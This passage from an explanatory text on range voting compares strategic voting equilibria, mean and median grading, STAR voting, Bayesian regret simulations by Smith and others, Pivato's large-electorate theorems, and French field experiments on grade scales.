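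Suppose some voters give a candidate 5 out of 10 in equilibrium. Their gain is linear in the grade, so 0 and 10 must be just as good for them as 5, or they would have chosen the better extreme. Each of them could instead toss a fair coin to choose between 0 and 10. The candidate's expected score wouldn't change, so neither would anyone's beliefs or best ballots. Every equilibrium with middle grades therefore has a counterpart with only extreme grades and the same likely winners, so range voting with any finite number of evenly spaced grades has the same equilibrium outcomes as approval voting.

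By the same argument, *cumulative voting*, which gives each voter a fixed number of points to divide among the candidates, is equivalent to plurality voting. Nuñez and Laslier conclude that an additive rule that limits the points for each candidate becomes more like approval voting as it gives voters more freedom.

If the grades in the table are the voters' utilities, the running example has only one equilibrium. A always gets 510 points, because the 51 voters who like A best give it a 10 and the 49 who like it least give it a 0. C gets nothing from the 51, so it can't have more than 490. Since A outscores C, a tie between A and B must be far more likely than one between B and C, so the 51 give B a 0. That leaves B with 490 points, also behind A. A tie between A and C must then be far more likely than one between B and C, so the 49, who prefer C to A, raise C's grade from 5 to 10. The final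 means are 5.10 for A and 4.90 for both B and C.

In a small electorate, a middle grade can be the only best choice. Imagine a committee that grades from 0 to 2. One member likes F best, then G, then H, and thinks that the other members' totals are one of these:

| | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| First possibility | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Second possibility | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The member gives F a 2 and H a 0. Giving G a 1 breaks its tie with H in the first case and lets F win in the second. A 0 would leave G and H tied in the first case, and a 2 would leave F and G tied in the second. The linear formula fails here because G's first point helps the member and the second hurts. Nuñez and Laslier give a full equilibrium like this, in which one voter's choice is random and another's only best ballot contains a middle grade. But according to *Overstating*, an earlier working paper on the same question,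 extra grades don't significantly change the set of possible winners in small elections.

All these results assume that people vote only to influence who wins. Macé suggests that many people vote to express an opinion, which would give them a reason to use middle grades however large the electorate is.

### Whether the Condorcet winner wins

In the running example, strategic voting elects A, the Condorcet winner. Laslier (2006), in *Strategic approval voting in a large electorate*, argues that strategic voting generally elects the Condorcet winner under approval voting. In a large electorate, the argument also applies to range voters who use only extreme grades.

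Laslier's voters approve every candidate they prefer to the expected leader, and they approve the leader only if they prefer the leader to the expected runner-up. Each voter therefore approves exactly one of the top two, so fewer than half the voters approve a runner-up who finishes behind the leader. Every other candidate's score is the share of voters who prefer that candidate to the leader. These scores are no higher than the runner-up's, so they are also below half. The leader therefore beats every other candidate head to head, which makes the leader the Condorcet winner. If there is no Condorcet winner, any equilibrium must have a tie for first or second place.

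Smith reaches the opposite conclusion with an example. Two candidates lead the polls, and the 73% of voters who prefer the first to the second give the first the top grade. The Condorcet winner, third in the polls, gets the top grade from only 51%.

The two results differ partly because Smith's poll can be wrong. In this example, the Condorcet winner finishes second, not third as the poll predicted. If a new poll showed that, voters would treat the Condorcet winner as a frontrunner, and the majority would prevail. Laslier considers only equilibria, in which voters' expectations about the candidates' order come true.

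They also disagree about how to grade the third candidate. Smith's voters compare this candidate with the average of the top two, and Laslier's compare the candidate with the leader alone. The difference can decide an election even when the poll is right. Suppose 100 voters have these utilities, and the polls put X first, Y second and Z third:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 voters | 10 | 0 | 2 |
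| 40 voters | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 8 voters | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| 7 voters | 0 | 2 | 10 |

Z is the Condorcet winner, beating X by 55 to 45 and Y by 60 to 40. Under the averaging rule, the first two groups give Z the bottom grade, because 2 is less than 5. X then gets 53 top grades, Y gets 47 and Z gets 15. These totals match the polls, so nobody has a reason to change their grades. Under the leader rule, the 40 voters who prefer Z to X also give Z the top grade. Z wins with 55 top grades, and after the next poll Z still has 55 to X's 45 and Y's 40.

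Which comparison is right depends on how Z could come to tie for first place. Suppose that the errors in the polls are independent, equally large and follow a bell curve. If X fell from 53 and Z rose from 15 by the same amount, they would tie at 34, but Y would still be ahead with 47. The most likely way for Z to tie for first is therefore for Y to fall too, leaving all three candidates near 38. Z's ties with X and with Y are then comparably likely, however large the electorate, which is roughly what Smith assumes. If Y had only 25, X and Z could tie for first at 34 even if Y's support didn't change. Z would then be overwhelmingly more likely to tie with X, the leader, than with Y, as the leader rule requires.

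Laslier's model replaces polling errors with a small chance that each vote goes unrecorded. Totals can then only fall, so Z ties for first only if X and Y both drop to Z's level, and again neither of Z's possible ties becomes negligible next to the other. The written proof compares only ties that share their stronger candidate, so it doesn't settle how voters should grade Z. The Condorcet result is safer to read as a statement about people who follow the leader rule. It is still useful because the rule is easy to follow, since voters need to know only who is likely to come first and second. The published version, *The Leader Rule* (Laslier 2009), starts from an assumption about how voters use the candidates' scores to judge the likelihood of ties.

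Laslier warns that bell curves can give badly wrong probabilities for very rare events, and ties in large elections are very rare. For example, if the counters record each of 100 votes with probability 0.99, the chance that they record exactly 50 is about 6 × 10⁻⁷². The matching bell curve gives about 10⁻⁵²⁷.

Neither model covers small committees. De Sinopoli, Dutta and Laslier give an example of approval voting in which sophisticated voters cast no votes for the Condorcet winner, and another in which an insincere ballot is part of a stable equilibrium.

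### Exaggerating under the mean and the median

Supporters of majority judgment argue that the median gives people less reason to exaggerate than the average does. The argument is clearest when a group is choosing a number instead of a candidate. Renault and Trannoy (2011), in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, study groups that choose a number from 0 to 1 by averaging their members' votes. The revenue from one French tax is divided among schools and training programmes in this way. Firms must pay the tax but can choose which institutions receive their share, and small firms typically give it all to one.

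Suppose three voters want a candidate's final grade to be 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. If they all vote honestly, the average is 0.2. But if the third votes 0.9 and the others vote 0, the average is 0.3, and nobody can gain by changing their vote, because the two who want a lower grade can't vote below 0. In every equilibrium, voters who want a grade higher than the outcome vote 1 and those who want a lower one vote 0. If the final grade is the median instead, the outcome is 0.2 and nobody has a reason to lie. For example, if the third voter votes 0.9 instead of 0.3, the median is still 0.2.

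Renault and Trannoy also calculate how far exaggeration can move the average. In a large group whose true average is *μ*, the strategic average must lie between 1 − √(1 − *μ*) and √*μ*. If *μ* is 0.5, it lies between 0.29 and 0.71, while the median of the honest votes could be anywhere from 0 to 1. For instance, if 51% of people want 1 and 49% want 0, the median is 1, but the average is 0.51 whether or not people vote strategically. So if we want an outcome near the true average, the mean can do better than the median even when people manipulate it.

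These results carry over to elections only for voters who care about a candidate's final grade. Under the median, a judge who wants a wine to end up with 15 out of 20 gains nothing by grading it 20 instead of 15. Most voters care more about who wins, and then the median protects less against strategic grading. Suppose a voter prefers *x*, but *y* has the higher median. The voter can lower *y*'s median only if they graded *y* at or above it. In that case their grade for *x*, which is higher still, is already above *x*'s median, and raising it has no effect. The voter can therefore lower *y*'s median or raise *x*'s, but not both. Under range voting, the same voter can lower *y*'s average and raise *x*'s, unless their grades are already extreme.

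Doing one of them can be enough:

| | *x* | *y* |
|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 7 | 9 |
| Voter 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Voter 3 | 9 | 8 |
| Median | 7 | 8 |

If voter 3 lowers *y*'s grade to 0, *y*'s median drops from 8 to 3 and *x* wins. Range voting elects *x* without this change, by 21 points to 20, so in this example voter 3 has a reason to exaggerate only when the median decides the winner.

The running example shows the opposite pattern. A already wins under majority judgment with honest grades, so the 51 have nothing to gain from lowering B's grade. If all voters use only the top and bottom grades, the mean and the median both elect the candidate with the most top grades.

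### Changing who runs or who votes

Election organisers can try to manipulate the result too, by adding or removing candidates or voters. If C withdraws from the running example and the voters rescale their grades, the winner changes from B to A, so an organiser who favours A has a reason to keep C off the ballot. Menton (2018), in *Normalized Range Voting Broadly Resists Control*, compares plain range voting with a version in which the counters rescale every ballot to fill the scale. Assuming that the organiser knows all the grades, Menton asks how hard it is to work out whether such a plan can succeed:

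| Organiser's plan | Plain range voting | Rescaled ballots |
|---|---|---|
| Add candidates to make someone win | Impossible | Hard |
| Add candidates to make someone lose | Easy | Hard |
| Remove candidates to make someone win | Easy | Hard |
| Remove rivals to make someone lose | Impossible | Hard |
| Add or remove voters to make someone win | Hard | Hard |
| Add or remove voters to make someone lose | Easy | Easy |

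"Hard" means *NP-hard*. Nobody knows a method that solves such problems quickly in every large case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

Under plain range voting, a candidate's total doesn't depend on who else is running. Adding a candidate can't turn an existing loser into the winner, and an organiser who wants to make someone win by removing candidates only needs to remove those with higher totals.

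Rescaling makes the totals depend on each other, and Menton's proof uses this to turn a known hard puzzle into an election. The puzzle is to pick a small number of items that includes at least one from each of several overlapping sets. In the election, the items are possible extra candidates, and the organiser wants *w* to beat *c*. Each set has a block of voters who give 2 points to the candidates in the set and 1 point to *c*. If none of those candidates runs, *c* is the block's favourite, and rescaling turns the 1 into a 2. To keep *c* at 1 point in every block, the organiser must add at least one candidate from every set. But each addition also takes some points from *w*, so the organiser can add only a few, and finding a few that cover every set solves the puzzle.

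NP-hardness offers limited protection in practice because it concerns the worst cases as the number of candidates grows. With ten possible extra candidates, an organiser can try all 1,024 combinations. Rescaling also makes possible two plans that plain range voting rules out. For an ordinary election with a short ballot, the added protection seems too small to justify allowing those two plans.

### An automatic runoff

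Mark Frohnmayer proposed STAR ("Score Then Automatic Runoff") voting in 2014 to reduce the reward for exaggeration. Voters grade the candidates from 0 to 5, and the two with the highest totals become finalists. The winner is the finalist whom more voters graded higher on those same ballots.

Under this method, with the honest grades in the running example, B and A are the finalists with 898 and 510 points, and A wins the runoff by 51 to 49. The 51 voters who prefer A can therefore give B an honest 8 and still win. The runoff also discourages voters from giving several candidates the top grade, since a ballot that grades both finalists equally has no effect on the runoff. A Condorcet loser can never win, because they would lose the runoff to any opponent.

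However, STAR voting fails several conditions that range voting satisfies. If a clone of B joins the running example, B and the clone become the finalists with 898 points each, and A misses the runoff. The method therefore fails independence of clones, and a party can gain by running two similar candidates.

It also fails participation, and a top grade for a favourite can backfire. Suppose H is sure to be a finalist and would beat F in the runoff but lose to G. Before the last voter arrives, G has 61 points and F has 60, so G would reach the runoff and win. The last voter likes F best and H least, and gives F 5, G 3 and H 0. F now leads G by 65 to 64, takes G's place in the runoff and loses to H. The voter would have done better to stay at home or to give F only a 3.

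STAR also fails reinforcement and reversal symmetry. Like range voting, it fails the majority condition, because a majority's favourite can miss the runoff if two other candidates have higher totals. Gibbard's theorem also applies to any system with a runoff. STAR voters have less reason to give B a 0, but they now have to guess who the finalists will be.

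## Simulations and theorems about voters' welfare

A rule can be open to strategic voting and still usually elect a good candidate. To measure how good the winners are, researchers use computer simulations, where they know every voter's utilities because the program generated them. The *Bayesian regret* of a voting rule is the average welfare lost by not always electing the candidate with the highest total utility. Smith traces the idea to a 1983 study by Robert Bordley, and through it to Harsanyi.

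### One simulated election

The documentation of SVVAMP includes an election with five voters and three candidates, whom we can call X, Y and Z. The program starts from the voters' utilities, and each voter rescales them to run from 0 to 1:

| | Utilities for X, Y, Z | Grades for X, Y, Z |
|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 0, −0.5, −1 | 1, 0.5, 0 |
| Voter 2 | 1, −1, 0.5 | 1, 0, 0.75 |
| Voter 3 | 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 1, 1, 0 |
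| Voter 4 | 0.5, 0, 1 | 0.5, 0, 1 |
| Voter 5 | −1, −1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Total | 1, −2, 1 | 3.5, 1.5, 2.75 |

X wins with 3.5 points. The regret is the highest total utility minus the winner's total utility. X and Z share the highest total utility, so the regret is 0.

Suppose voter 5's utility for Z is 2 instead of 1. The rescaled grades stay the same and X still wins, but Z's total utility is now 2, so the regret is 1. The program estimates the Bayesian regret by simulating many elections, each with new utilities, and averaging the regret.

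### Smith's study

Smith's paper of 2000 compares 30 systems in this way, counting honest and strategic voting under the same rule as separate systems. In the simplest elections, every voter has a random utility between 0 and 1 for each candidate. In others, voters and candidates have random positions on one to four issues, and a voter's utility is higher for candidates with similar positions. In the last group, utilities follow a bell curve, which is the limit as the number of issues grows. These six settings, combined with six electorate sizes from 5 to 200 voters and two to five candidates, make 144 scenarios. Each regret in the tables is an average over at least 666,666 elections.

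These are the regrets for 20 voters with random utilities between 0 and 1:

| | 3 candidates | 5 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest voters** | | |
| Range voting | 0.093 | 0.049 |
| Borda count | 0.147 | 0.131 |
| Approval voting | 0.140 | 0.206 |
| A Condorcet rule | 0.190 | 0.222 |
| Instant-runoff voting | 0.219 | 0.323 |
| Plurality voting | 0.261 | 0.486 |
| **Strategic voters** | | |
| Range voting | 0.226 | 0.316 |
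| Borda count | 0.507 | 0.702 |
| A Condorcet rule | 0.507 | 0.863 |
| Instant-runoff voting | 0.507 | 0.915 |
| Plurality voting | 0.507 | 0.915 |
| **Random winner** | 1.094 | 1.502 |

Range voting had the lowest regret, or tied for it, in all 144 scenarios, whether voters were honest or strategic. Smith concludes that plurality voting causes 3 to 10 times as much regret as range voting with honest voters, and 2.3 to 3.0 times as much with strategic ones. The ratios in this table are similar, from 2.8 to 9.8 with honest voters and from 2.2 to 2.9 with strategic ones.

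Steven Brams objected that many voters know little about the candidates. Smith therefore reran the 200-voter elections with a random error added to each utility before the vote. Range voting still came first, but its lead shrank. When the errors were about as large as the whole utility scale, honest plurality voting with five candidates had a regret of 3.86, only 11% more than range voting's 3.49. Choosing the winner at random gave a regret of 4.75.

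A later web page, *Range voting produces the highest voter satisfaction index*, refers to 720 models. That is five times 144, which would fit running every scenario without errors and with each of the four kinds of error in the paper. The page converts regret into a percentage, on which a random winner scores 0% and a rule that always elects the best candidate scores 100%:

satisfaction = 1 − (regret of the rule) / (regret of a random winner)

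In one of the page's two models, strategic plurality voting scores 39.07%, matching the last column of the table. By the same formula, range voting scores 79% with strategic voters and 97% with honest ones. The page concludes that range voting improves on plurality about as much as plurality improves on a random choice, and so doubles the benefit of inventing democracy. That is roughly true of the strategic scores (0%, 39% and 79%) but not of the honest ones (0%, 68% and 97%).

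### How the design affects the result

Smith campaigns for range voting, which is a reason to check the study's design but not to dismiss its results. The program was public, and anyone could change its assumptions.

Judging voting rules by total utility favours range voting, because its regret would be zero by definition if honest voters wrote down their actual utilities. Smith complains that an older measure, how often a rule elects the Condorcet winner, was "intentionally contrived" to make Condorcet's rule look best, but the same complaint applies to total utility.

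Honest range voting has some regret in the study only because voters rescale their utilities. With two candidates, rescaling makes range voting equivalent to majority rule, and nearly every system in the 20-voter elections has the same regret, 0.142. Smith finds that the majority's choice has the lower total utility in about 10% of such elections. Samuel Merrill had earlier found majority rule perfect with two candidates, and Smith takes this as a sign of a bug. But measuring welfare by rescaled utilities would give the same result without any bug.

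Adding candidates reduces honest range voting's regret because it makes the voters' stakes more alike, so rescaling distorts the totals less. A voter's stake is the gap between their highest and lowest utilities. When utilities are random numbers from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of the stakes is 71% of their average with two candidates but only 27% with five. If real stakes are more unequal than this, the study underestimates the regret of range voting.

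The strategic results have a more serious problem. Strategic voters need to know who is leading the polls, and the program always makes candidates 1 and 2 the leaders, whatever the voters think of them. Smith justifies this by symmetry, since the program generates every candidate's utilities in the same way. But real polls tend to favour candidates whom many voters like, and the simulated polls contain no information about which candidates those are.

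Under plurality voting, strategic voters choose between the two supposed frontrunners, so the rule amounts to a majority vote between two random candidates. The study also tests that procedure separately, and with five candidates its regret is 0.91523, compared with 0.91522 for strategic plurality voting. Range voters can also give the top grade to other candidates, so a popular outsider can still win. The strategic half of the table therefore mainly shows how well each rule performs when the polls are worthless. Range voting performs best, which is a real advantage, but its lead could be much smaller when the polls are informative.

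The results for the ranked methods also depend on the strategy the program assigns to voters. Under the Condorcet rule and instant-runoff voting, everyone puts one frontrunner first and the other last, and ranks the remaining candidates honestly. Smith argues that fully strategic voters would cause even more regret, and cites the Borda count as support. But the tables show the opposite. With five candidates, the Borda count's regret is 0.70 when voters are fully strategic and 1.21 when they are honest about everyone except the frontrunners.

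Even that comparison is doubtful. With three candidates, both strategies leave exactly 1 point for the third candidate, so they should produce identical ballots. But their regrets are 0.51 and 0.80, which suggests that the program did not implement one of the strategies as described.

Without assigning strategies to voters, SVVAMP can calculate whether those who prefer some other candidate to the winner could elect that candidate by changing their ballots together. In the five-voter election above, voters 4 and 5 prefer Z to X. If voter 4 lowers X's grade from 0.5 to 0, X still wins by 3 points to 2.75, and these two voters have no other way to help Z.

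Voters might also be honest under one rule and strategic under another. In the table, the Borda count, approval voting and the Condorcet rule with honest voters all have lower regret than range voting with strategic voters. Smith accepts that the Condorcet rule would come first if its voters were honest and range voters were strategic, but thinks this would require Condorcet voters to believe wrongly that honesty is their best strategy. They might also be honest because they can't work out a better strategy, and Smith lists the best strategy for that rule as an open question.

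Finally, the choice of winner has little effect on voters' welfare in these elections. With 200 voters and five candidates, electing a random candidate instead of the best one loses 4.75 units of utility in total, or 0.024 per voter on a scale from 0 to 1. With a million voters, the loss would be about 0.0003 each. Pivato (2013) explains in *Statistical utilitarianism* that when all utilities are independent draws from the same distribution, every candidate ends up with almost the same average in a large electorate. The ratios between the rules' losses stay large even though the losses themselves are tiny.

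### Other simulations

Jameson Quinn, a statistician, uses the same kind of percentage and calls it *voter satisfaction efficiency*. Wolk, Quinn and Ogren (2023), in *STAR Voting, equality of voice, and voter satisfaction*, try to make the simulated voters more realistic. They argue that independent random utilities produce too many majority cycles, while placing all voters on a single bell curve produces too few. Their program sorts voters into clusters with similar opinions, and the clusters can differ from one group of issues to another.

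Their polls also reflect what the voters think. Each voter tells the pollster which candidates they approve of, meaning those they rate at least 70% of the way from an average candidate to their favourite. The program then adds a random error with a standard deviation of five percentage points. Voters can use the result to judge who has a chance.

Wolk and colleagues find that every alternative they tested gives voters much less reason to think about who is electable than plurality voting does. They report that STAR voting, approval voting with a runoff, and a Condorcet rule go further towards giving everyone an equally weighted vote. Unlike range voting, all three use head-to-head comparisons to settle the result.

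Wolk and colleagues recommend STAR voting, so this study also comes from advocates, although they say that Quinn had expected the simulations to favour methods like majority judgment. *Election Accuracy*, a page by the Equal Vote Coalition, which campaigns for STAR voting, says that Quinn joined the coalition's board in 2020. The page also cites several newer simulations as evidence that STAR does particularly well when there are many candidates.

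According to Wolk and colleagues, a scale from 0 to 5 gave noticeably better winners in Quinn's simulations than coarser scales, and finer scales did little better. This is some evidence against Hillinger's preference for three grades, at least if voters' opinions are as detailed as the simulated ones.

Other results support the suspicion that uninformative polls exaggerate the harm from strategic voting. *A Satisficing Voter Model*, by eigentaylor, uses a polling-based model adapted from Quinn's and finds that range voting, approval voting, STAR and Condorcet rules all appear nearly optimal when voters are strategic, though the page warns that the adaptation may contain mistakes. *Asymptotic utilitarianism in scoring rules* (Pivato, 2016) cites simulations by Aki Lehtinen in which strategic voting often *increases* total utility under the Borda count and approval voting. This can happen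 because a voter who cares a lot about stopping a frontrunner has more reason to change their ballot than one who hardly cares.

### When large electorates choose well

Simulations give results only for the utilities that the program generates. Pivato instead proves that, under certain statistical conditions, range voting in a large electorate almost always elects the candidate with the highest total utility.

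In the model, voter *i*'s utilities run from 0 for the worst candidate to *c*ᵢ for the best, so *c*ᵢ is the voter's stake. Dividing by the stake gives numbers *u*ᵢ(*x*) between 0 and 1. The voter tries to report these numbers but makes an error *e*ᵢ(*x*), because people don't know their own utilities perfectly. The true average utility of *x* then differs from its mean grade by the average over all voters of

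(*c*ᵢ − 1)*u*ᵢ(*x*) − *e*ᵢ(*x*)

The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The stakes are independent of each other, all have an expected value of 1, and have variances of at most *S*.
- The errors are independent between voters and of the stakes, have an expected value of 0, and have variances of at most *E*.
- The best candidate's average utility exceeds every other candidate's by at least some fixed amount, however large the electorate grows.

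Each voter's term in the average then has an expected value of 0. With *n* voters, the variance of the average is at most (*S* + *E*)/*n*, which shrinks towards 0 as *n* grows. The mean grades therefore approach the true averages, and the probability that range voting elects the best candidate approaches 1.

Pivato also shows how many voters are enough. Without the third assumption, the chance that the winner's average utility is more than *δ* below the best is less than *p* if there are *m* candidates and at least

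4*m*(*S* + *E*) / (*pδ*²)

voters. Suppose there are three candidates, the standard deviation is 1 for the stakes and 0.2 for the errors, and we want a 95% chance of coming within 0.05 of the best. The formula gives 99,840 voters. This is a cautious bound, so a smaller electorate may do just as well.

The 2013 paper had a similar formula with 8 in place of 4*m*, and gave an example in which 600,000 voters were enough. But the errors affect who wins, so the proof has to control them for every candidate, not just two. With five candidates, the later formula raises the number in that example from 600,000 to 1.5 million.

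### What other rules need

Pivato also proves similar theorems for approval voting and the Borda count, but they need stronger assumptions about utilities because the ballots contain less information. One version for approval voting assumes that all voters' utilities for all candidates are independent draws from the same distribution, whereas the range voting theorem allows any pattern of utilities between 0 and 1.

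With three candidates, the Borda count gives the best points for voters' welfare if voters' utilities come from a symmetric distribution, however they rank the candidates. With seven candidates and utilities on a bell curve, the best points for the top four places are 1, 0.56, 0.26 and 0 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the Borda count gives 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. Utilities on a bell curve are bunched in the middle, so the best rule has larger gaps between the points for the highest and lowest places.

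Condorcet rules can also elect the candidate with the highest total utility. For any two candidates, each voter's difference is the utility they get from the first minus the utility they get from the second. The majority prefers the first candidate if the median difference is positive, and the first has the higher total utility if the mean difference is positive. Pivato proves that if the median and mean have the same sign for every pair, the Condorcet winner exists and has the highest total utility. If the grades in the running example are utilities, it fails this condition, because the median for A compared with B is 2 and the mean is −3.88.

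### Errors that don't cancel

All of these results for range voting rely on errors cancelling out. Suppose instead that voters' errors about a candidate are correlated, for example because they all saw the same misleading campaign. If each error has variance *E* and any two have correlation *r*, the variance of their average is

*E*[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*]

which never falls below *rE*. With a correlation of only 0.1, millions of voters are no more accurate than ten independent ones.

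Stakes cause the same problem if they are correlated with opinions. If A's supporters in the running example have five times the stakes of B's supporters, A has the higher total utility, but rescaled ballots still elect B. Making both groups a million times larger doesn't change this, because the average stake within each group stays the same. The theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes that every voter has the same expected stake.

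According to the 2013 paper, this assumption loses no generality, since we can multiply a voter's utilities by the voter's expected stake. That works for an observer who can see the multiplied utilities, but not for range voting with rescaled ballots, which all run from 0 to 1.

Pivato acknowledges that voters in the same community or social group may have correlated utilities, stakes and errors, and that data contradict the assumption of independence. The results extend to weak correlations, such as those within families in a large country, but not to a shared error that affects all voters equally, however large the electorate is.

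The range voting theorem also assumes honest ballots. Pivato points to his work with Matías Núñez on a modified rule that makes honesty the best strategy for almost everyone in a large electorate. Under this rule, each voter has a small chance of deciding the result alone, and so has a reason to report their true preferences. The drawback is a tiny probability of electing a bad candidate.

### A few voters with far more at stake

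Rescaling ballots can cause an unlimited loss of welfare. Suppose a town of 100 people must choose between a park and a flood wall. The park is worth 1 unit of utility to 90 residents, and the wall is worth nothing to them. The other ten live by the river, and the wall is worth *s* units to them and the park nothing.

Everyone grades honestly but rescales to the full range from 0 to 10. The park wins by 900 points to 100, whatever *s* is. The park's total utility is 90 and the wall's is 10*s*, so when *s* is greater than 9, the town loses 10*s* − 90 units:

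| Value of the wall to each river resident | Welfare lost |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 9,910 |
| 1,000,000 | 9,999,910 |

The river residents can't prevent this by voting strategically, because they already give the wall 10 and the park 0. A town a thousand times larger with the same proportions would lose just as much per person. Smith's elections with utilities between 0 and 1 could never produce such a case, because no voter's stake can be greater than 1.

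Majority rule, approval voting and the Borda count would choose the park too, so the example gives no reason to prefer them. Range voting can do better only if voters don't rescale. If *s* is 10 and everyone reports their actual utilities as grades, the wall wins 100 points to 90. But if two of the 90 rescale and give the park 10 instead of 1, the park wins 108 to 100.

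## Experiments with voters and uses in real elections

French researchers have studied how people fill in range ballots by setting up a second polling station beside the official one on the day of a presidential election. Theorists and programmers have to make assumptions about this behavior. According to *Framed Field Experiments* (2010), the experiments began in 2002 with a test of approval voting among 5,000 voters. Tests of scales with more than two grades followed in 2007.

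### Who gained in 2012

In *Who's Favored by Evaluative Voting*, Baujard, Igersheim and colleagues (2014) report an experiment held during the first round of the 2012 election. At five polling stations, they asked people who had just cast their official ballots to vote again, once by approval voting and once by range voting. The range voting scale was 0, 1, 2 in Saint-Étienne, −1, 0, 1 in the village of Louvigny in Normandy, and 0 to 20 in Strasbourg. French schools mark from 0 to 20, so voters already knew that scale. Of the 4,319 people who voted officially at these stations, 2,340 took part.

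The volunteers were further to the left than their neighbours, and the three places were not typical of France. The researchers therefore used only the 1,294 participants who said how they had voted officially, and weighted their ballots to match the national result. Six of the ten candidates then ranked as follows:

| | Official vote | Official rank | Approval | −1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 0 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
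| François Hollande | 28.6% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nicolas Sarkozy | 27.2% | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Marine Le Pen | 17.9% | 3 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Jean-Luc Mélenchon | 11.1% | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| François Bayrou | 9.1% | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Eva Joly | 2.3% | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

Baujard and colleagues call Sarkozy and Le Pen *exclusive* candidates, because their own voters liked them and most others rejected them. Among people who had officially voted for someone else, 19% approved of Sarkozy and 12% approved of Le Pen. The *inclusive* candidates Bayrou and Mélenchon received 33% and 31% approval by the same measure. In the 100-voter example, A is an exclusive candidate and B is an inclusive one.

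Inclusive candidates gain partly because voters can support several people at once, and partly because some of their supporters vote for someone else in the official vote. On the scale from 0 to 20, 8.8% of participants had officially voted for a candidate they had not given their highest grade. Half of these votes went to Hollande.

Baujard and colleagues describe Bayrou as presumably the Condorcet winner. If so, range voting failed to elect a Condorcet winner using real voters' grades, because Hollande won on all three scales. His margin was tiny on the shorter scales (0.94 to 0.92 on the 0, 1, 2 scale) but larger in Strasbourg, where he averaged 9.70 and Bayrou 8.22.

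These ranks depend heavily on the weighting, which moved Sarkozy from fifth in approvals, with 30% of voters, to second, with 40%. In Strasbourg, a declared Le Pen voter's ballot counted 16 times as much as a declared Joly voter's. The correction works only if the few Le Pen voters who volunteered graded the candidates as those who declined would have. The contrast between exclusive and inclusive candidates is therefore more reliable than any particular rank.

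### Negative grades

Adding the same number to every grade on a scale can't change the winner unless voters fill in their ballots differently, and the French experiments show that they do. Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues (2017), in *How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting*, compared the two three-grade scales from 2012. When they added 1 to every grade given on the scale −1, 0, 1, the average was 0.82, compared with 0.56 on the scale 0, 1, 2.

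Part of this difference came from blanks, which counted as 0, the lowest grade on one scale and the middle grade on the other. But voters also graded the candidates they approved differently on the two scales. In Louvigny, 73% of ballots gave every approved candidate the top grade, +1. In Saint-Étienne, where there were two positive grades, on 53% of ballots the lowest grade given to an approved candidate was the middle one.

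Le Pen ranked fifth on the scale 0, 1, 2 but eighth on −1, 0, 1, behind three minor candidates. Changing the value of the top grade would not make the two rankings match. A +1 would have to be worth about 7.5 points to put her back in fifth place, and at that value Mélenchon would overtake Bayrou for second.

A later experiment removed the problem with blanks. In 2017, Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon (2020), in *Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting*, handed out different ballots at random within the same Strasbourg polling stations and counted every blank as the lowest grade. About 250 people used each of the three-grade scales. These are some of the averages, again with 1 added to the grades on the second scale:

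| | 0, 1, 2 | −1, 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Jean-Luc Mélenchon | 1.22 | 1.21 |
| Benoît Hamon | 1.09 | 1.28 |
| Emmanuel Macron | 1.01 | 1.11 |
| Marine Le Pen | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Nicolas Dupont-Aignan | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Jacques Cheminade | 0.14 | 0.37 |

Including a negative grade in the scale hardly changed Le Pen's average but significantly raised the averages of all six minor candidates, including Dupont-Aignan and Cheminade. Many voters who didn't approve of a little-known candidate were willing to give a 0 when it was the lowest grade, but reluctant to give a −1. Voters who rejected Le Pen gave her the lowest grade whatever its label.

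Hamon also overtook Mélenchon, so the two labellings produced different winners. There were so few ballots that this reversal could be due to chance, and Mélenchon led under both labellings when the scale had four grades. The effect on minor candidates is much better established, because it appeared with both three and four grades. So Hillinger's scale of 1, 0 and −1 would probably help unknown candidates more than a scale of 2, 1 and 0.

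### Middle grades and unused top grades

In a large election, voters who care only about who wins should use just the top and bottom grades, but few of the French participants did. In the 2017 experiment in Hérouville, a suburb of Caen, 350 people had a scale from 0 to 3 and 311 had a scale from 0 to 5. Only 11.7% of ballots on the shorter scale and 4.5% on the longer one contained only the top and bottom grades.

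Some of those middle grades went to candidates with no chance of winning, so they could not affect the result. Counting only the grades for the five major candidates gives a fairer test. The share of ballots with only extreme grades then rises to 18% and 8.7%, still far below the prediction.

Many participants also left the top grade unused, although giving it to a favourite can never hurt a voter who wants that candidate to win. Participants used the full range, from the lowest grade to the highest, on 84% of ballots with a 0 to 3 scale and 65% of those with a 0 to 5 scale. On the 0 to 20 scale in 2012, only 2.94% of all grades were 20s. With ten candidates on each ballot, that is an average of 0.29 20s per ballot, so at least 70% of the weighted ballots gave nobody a 20.

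More than a third of the voters in Hérouville who graded candidates from 0 to 5 did not use the full scale, although the theories of voters' welfare assume that people rescale their utilities to fill it. A voter whose highest grade is 3 and lowest is 0 has only 60% of the possible influence on the contest between the candidates given those grades.

Baujard and colleagues regard this unequal influence as a drawback of longer scales. Sylvain Spinelli, who heads a French association that campaigns for range voting, defends it as a way of "abstaining just a bit". This is reasonable for voters who know they are giving up some influence, but Spinelli also suspects that some people confuse voting with marking schoolwork, where a teacher has no reason to favour extreme grades.

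### How many grades voters need

The length of the scale had little effect on the results. In Hérouville, each major candidate's average, as a share of the top grade, differed by at most 0.04 between the two scales. Only two of the eleven candidates, both little known, had significantly different averages at the 5% level. They did better on the longer scale, by 0.03 and 0.02. Baujard and colleagues see this as a possible advantage for unknown candidates, but the evidence is weak, since eleven comparisons at this level would produce a false positive fairly often.

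The 2012 data are similar. If we divide the scale from 0 to 20 into three equal bands, 60% of the grades fall in the lowest, 23% in the middle and 17% in the highest. On the scale 0, 1, 2, 61% of the grades were 0, 22% were 1 and 17% were 2.

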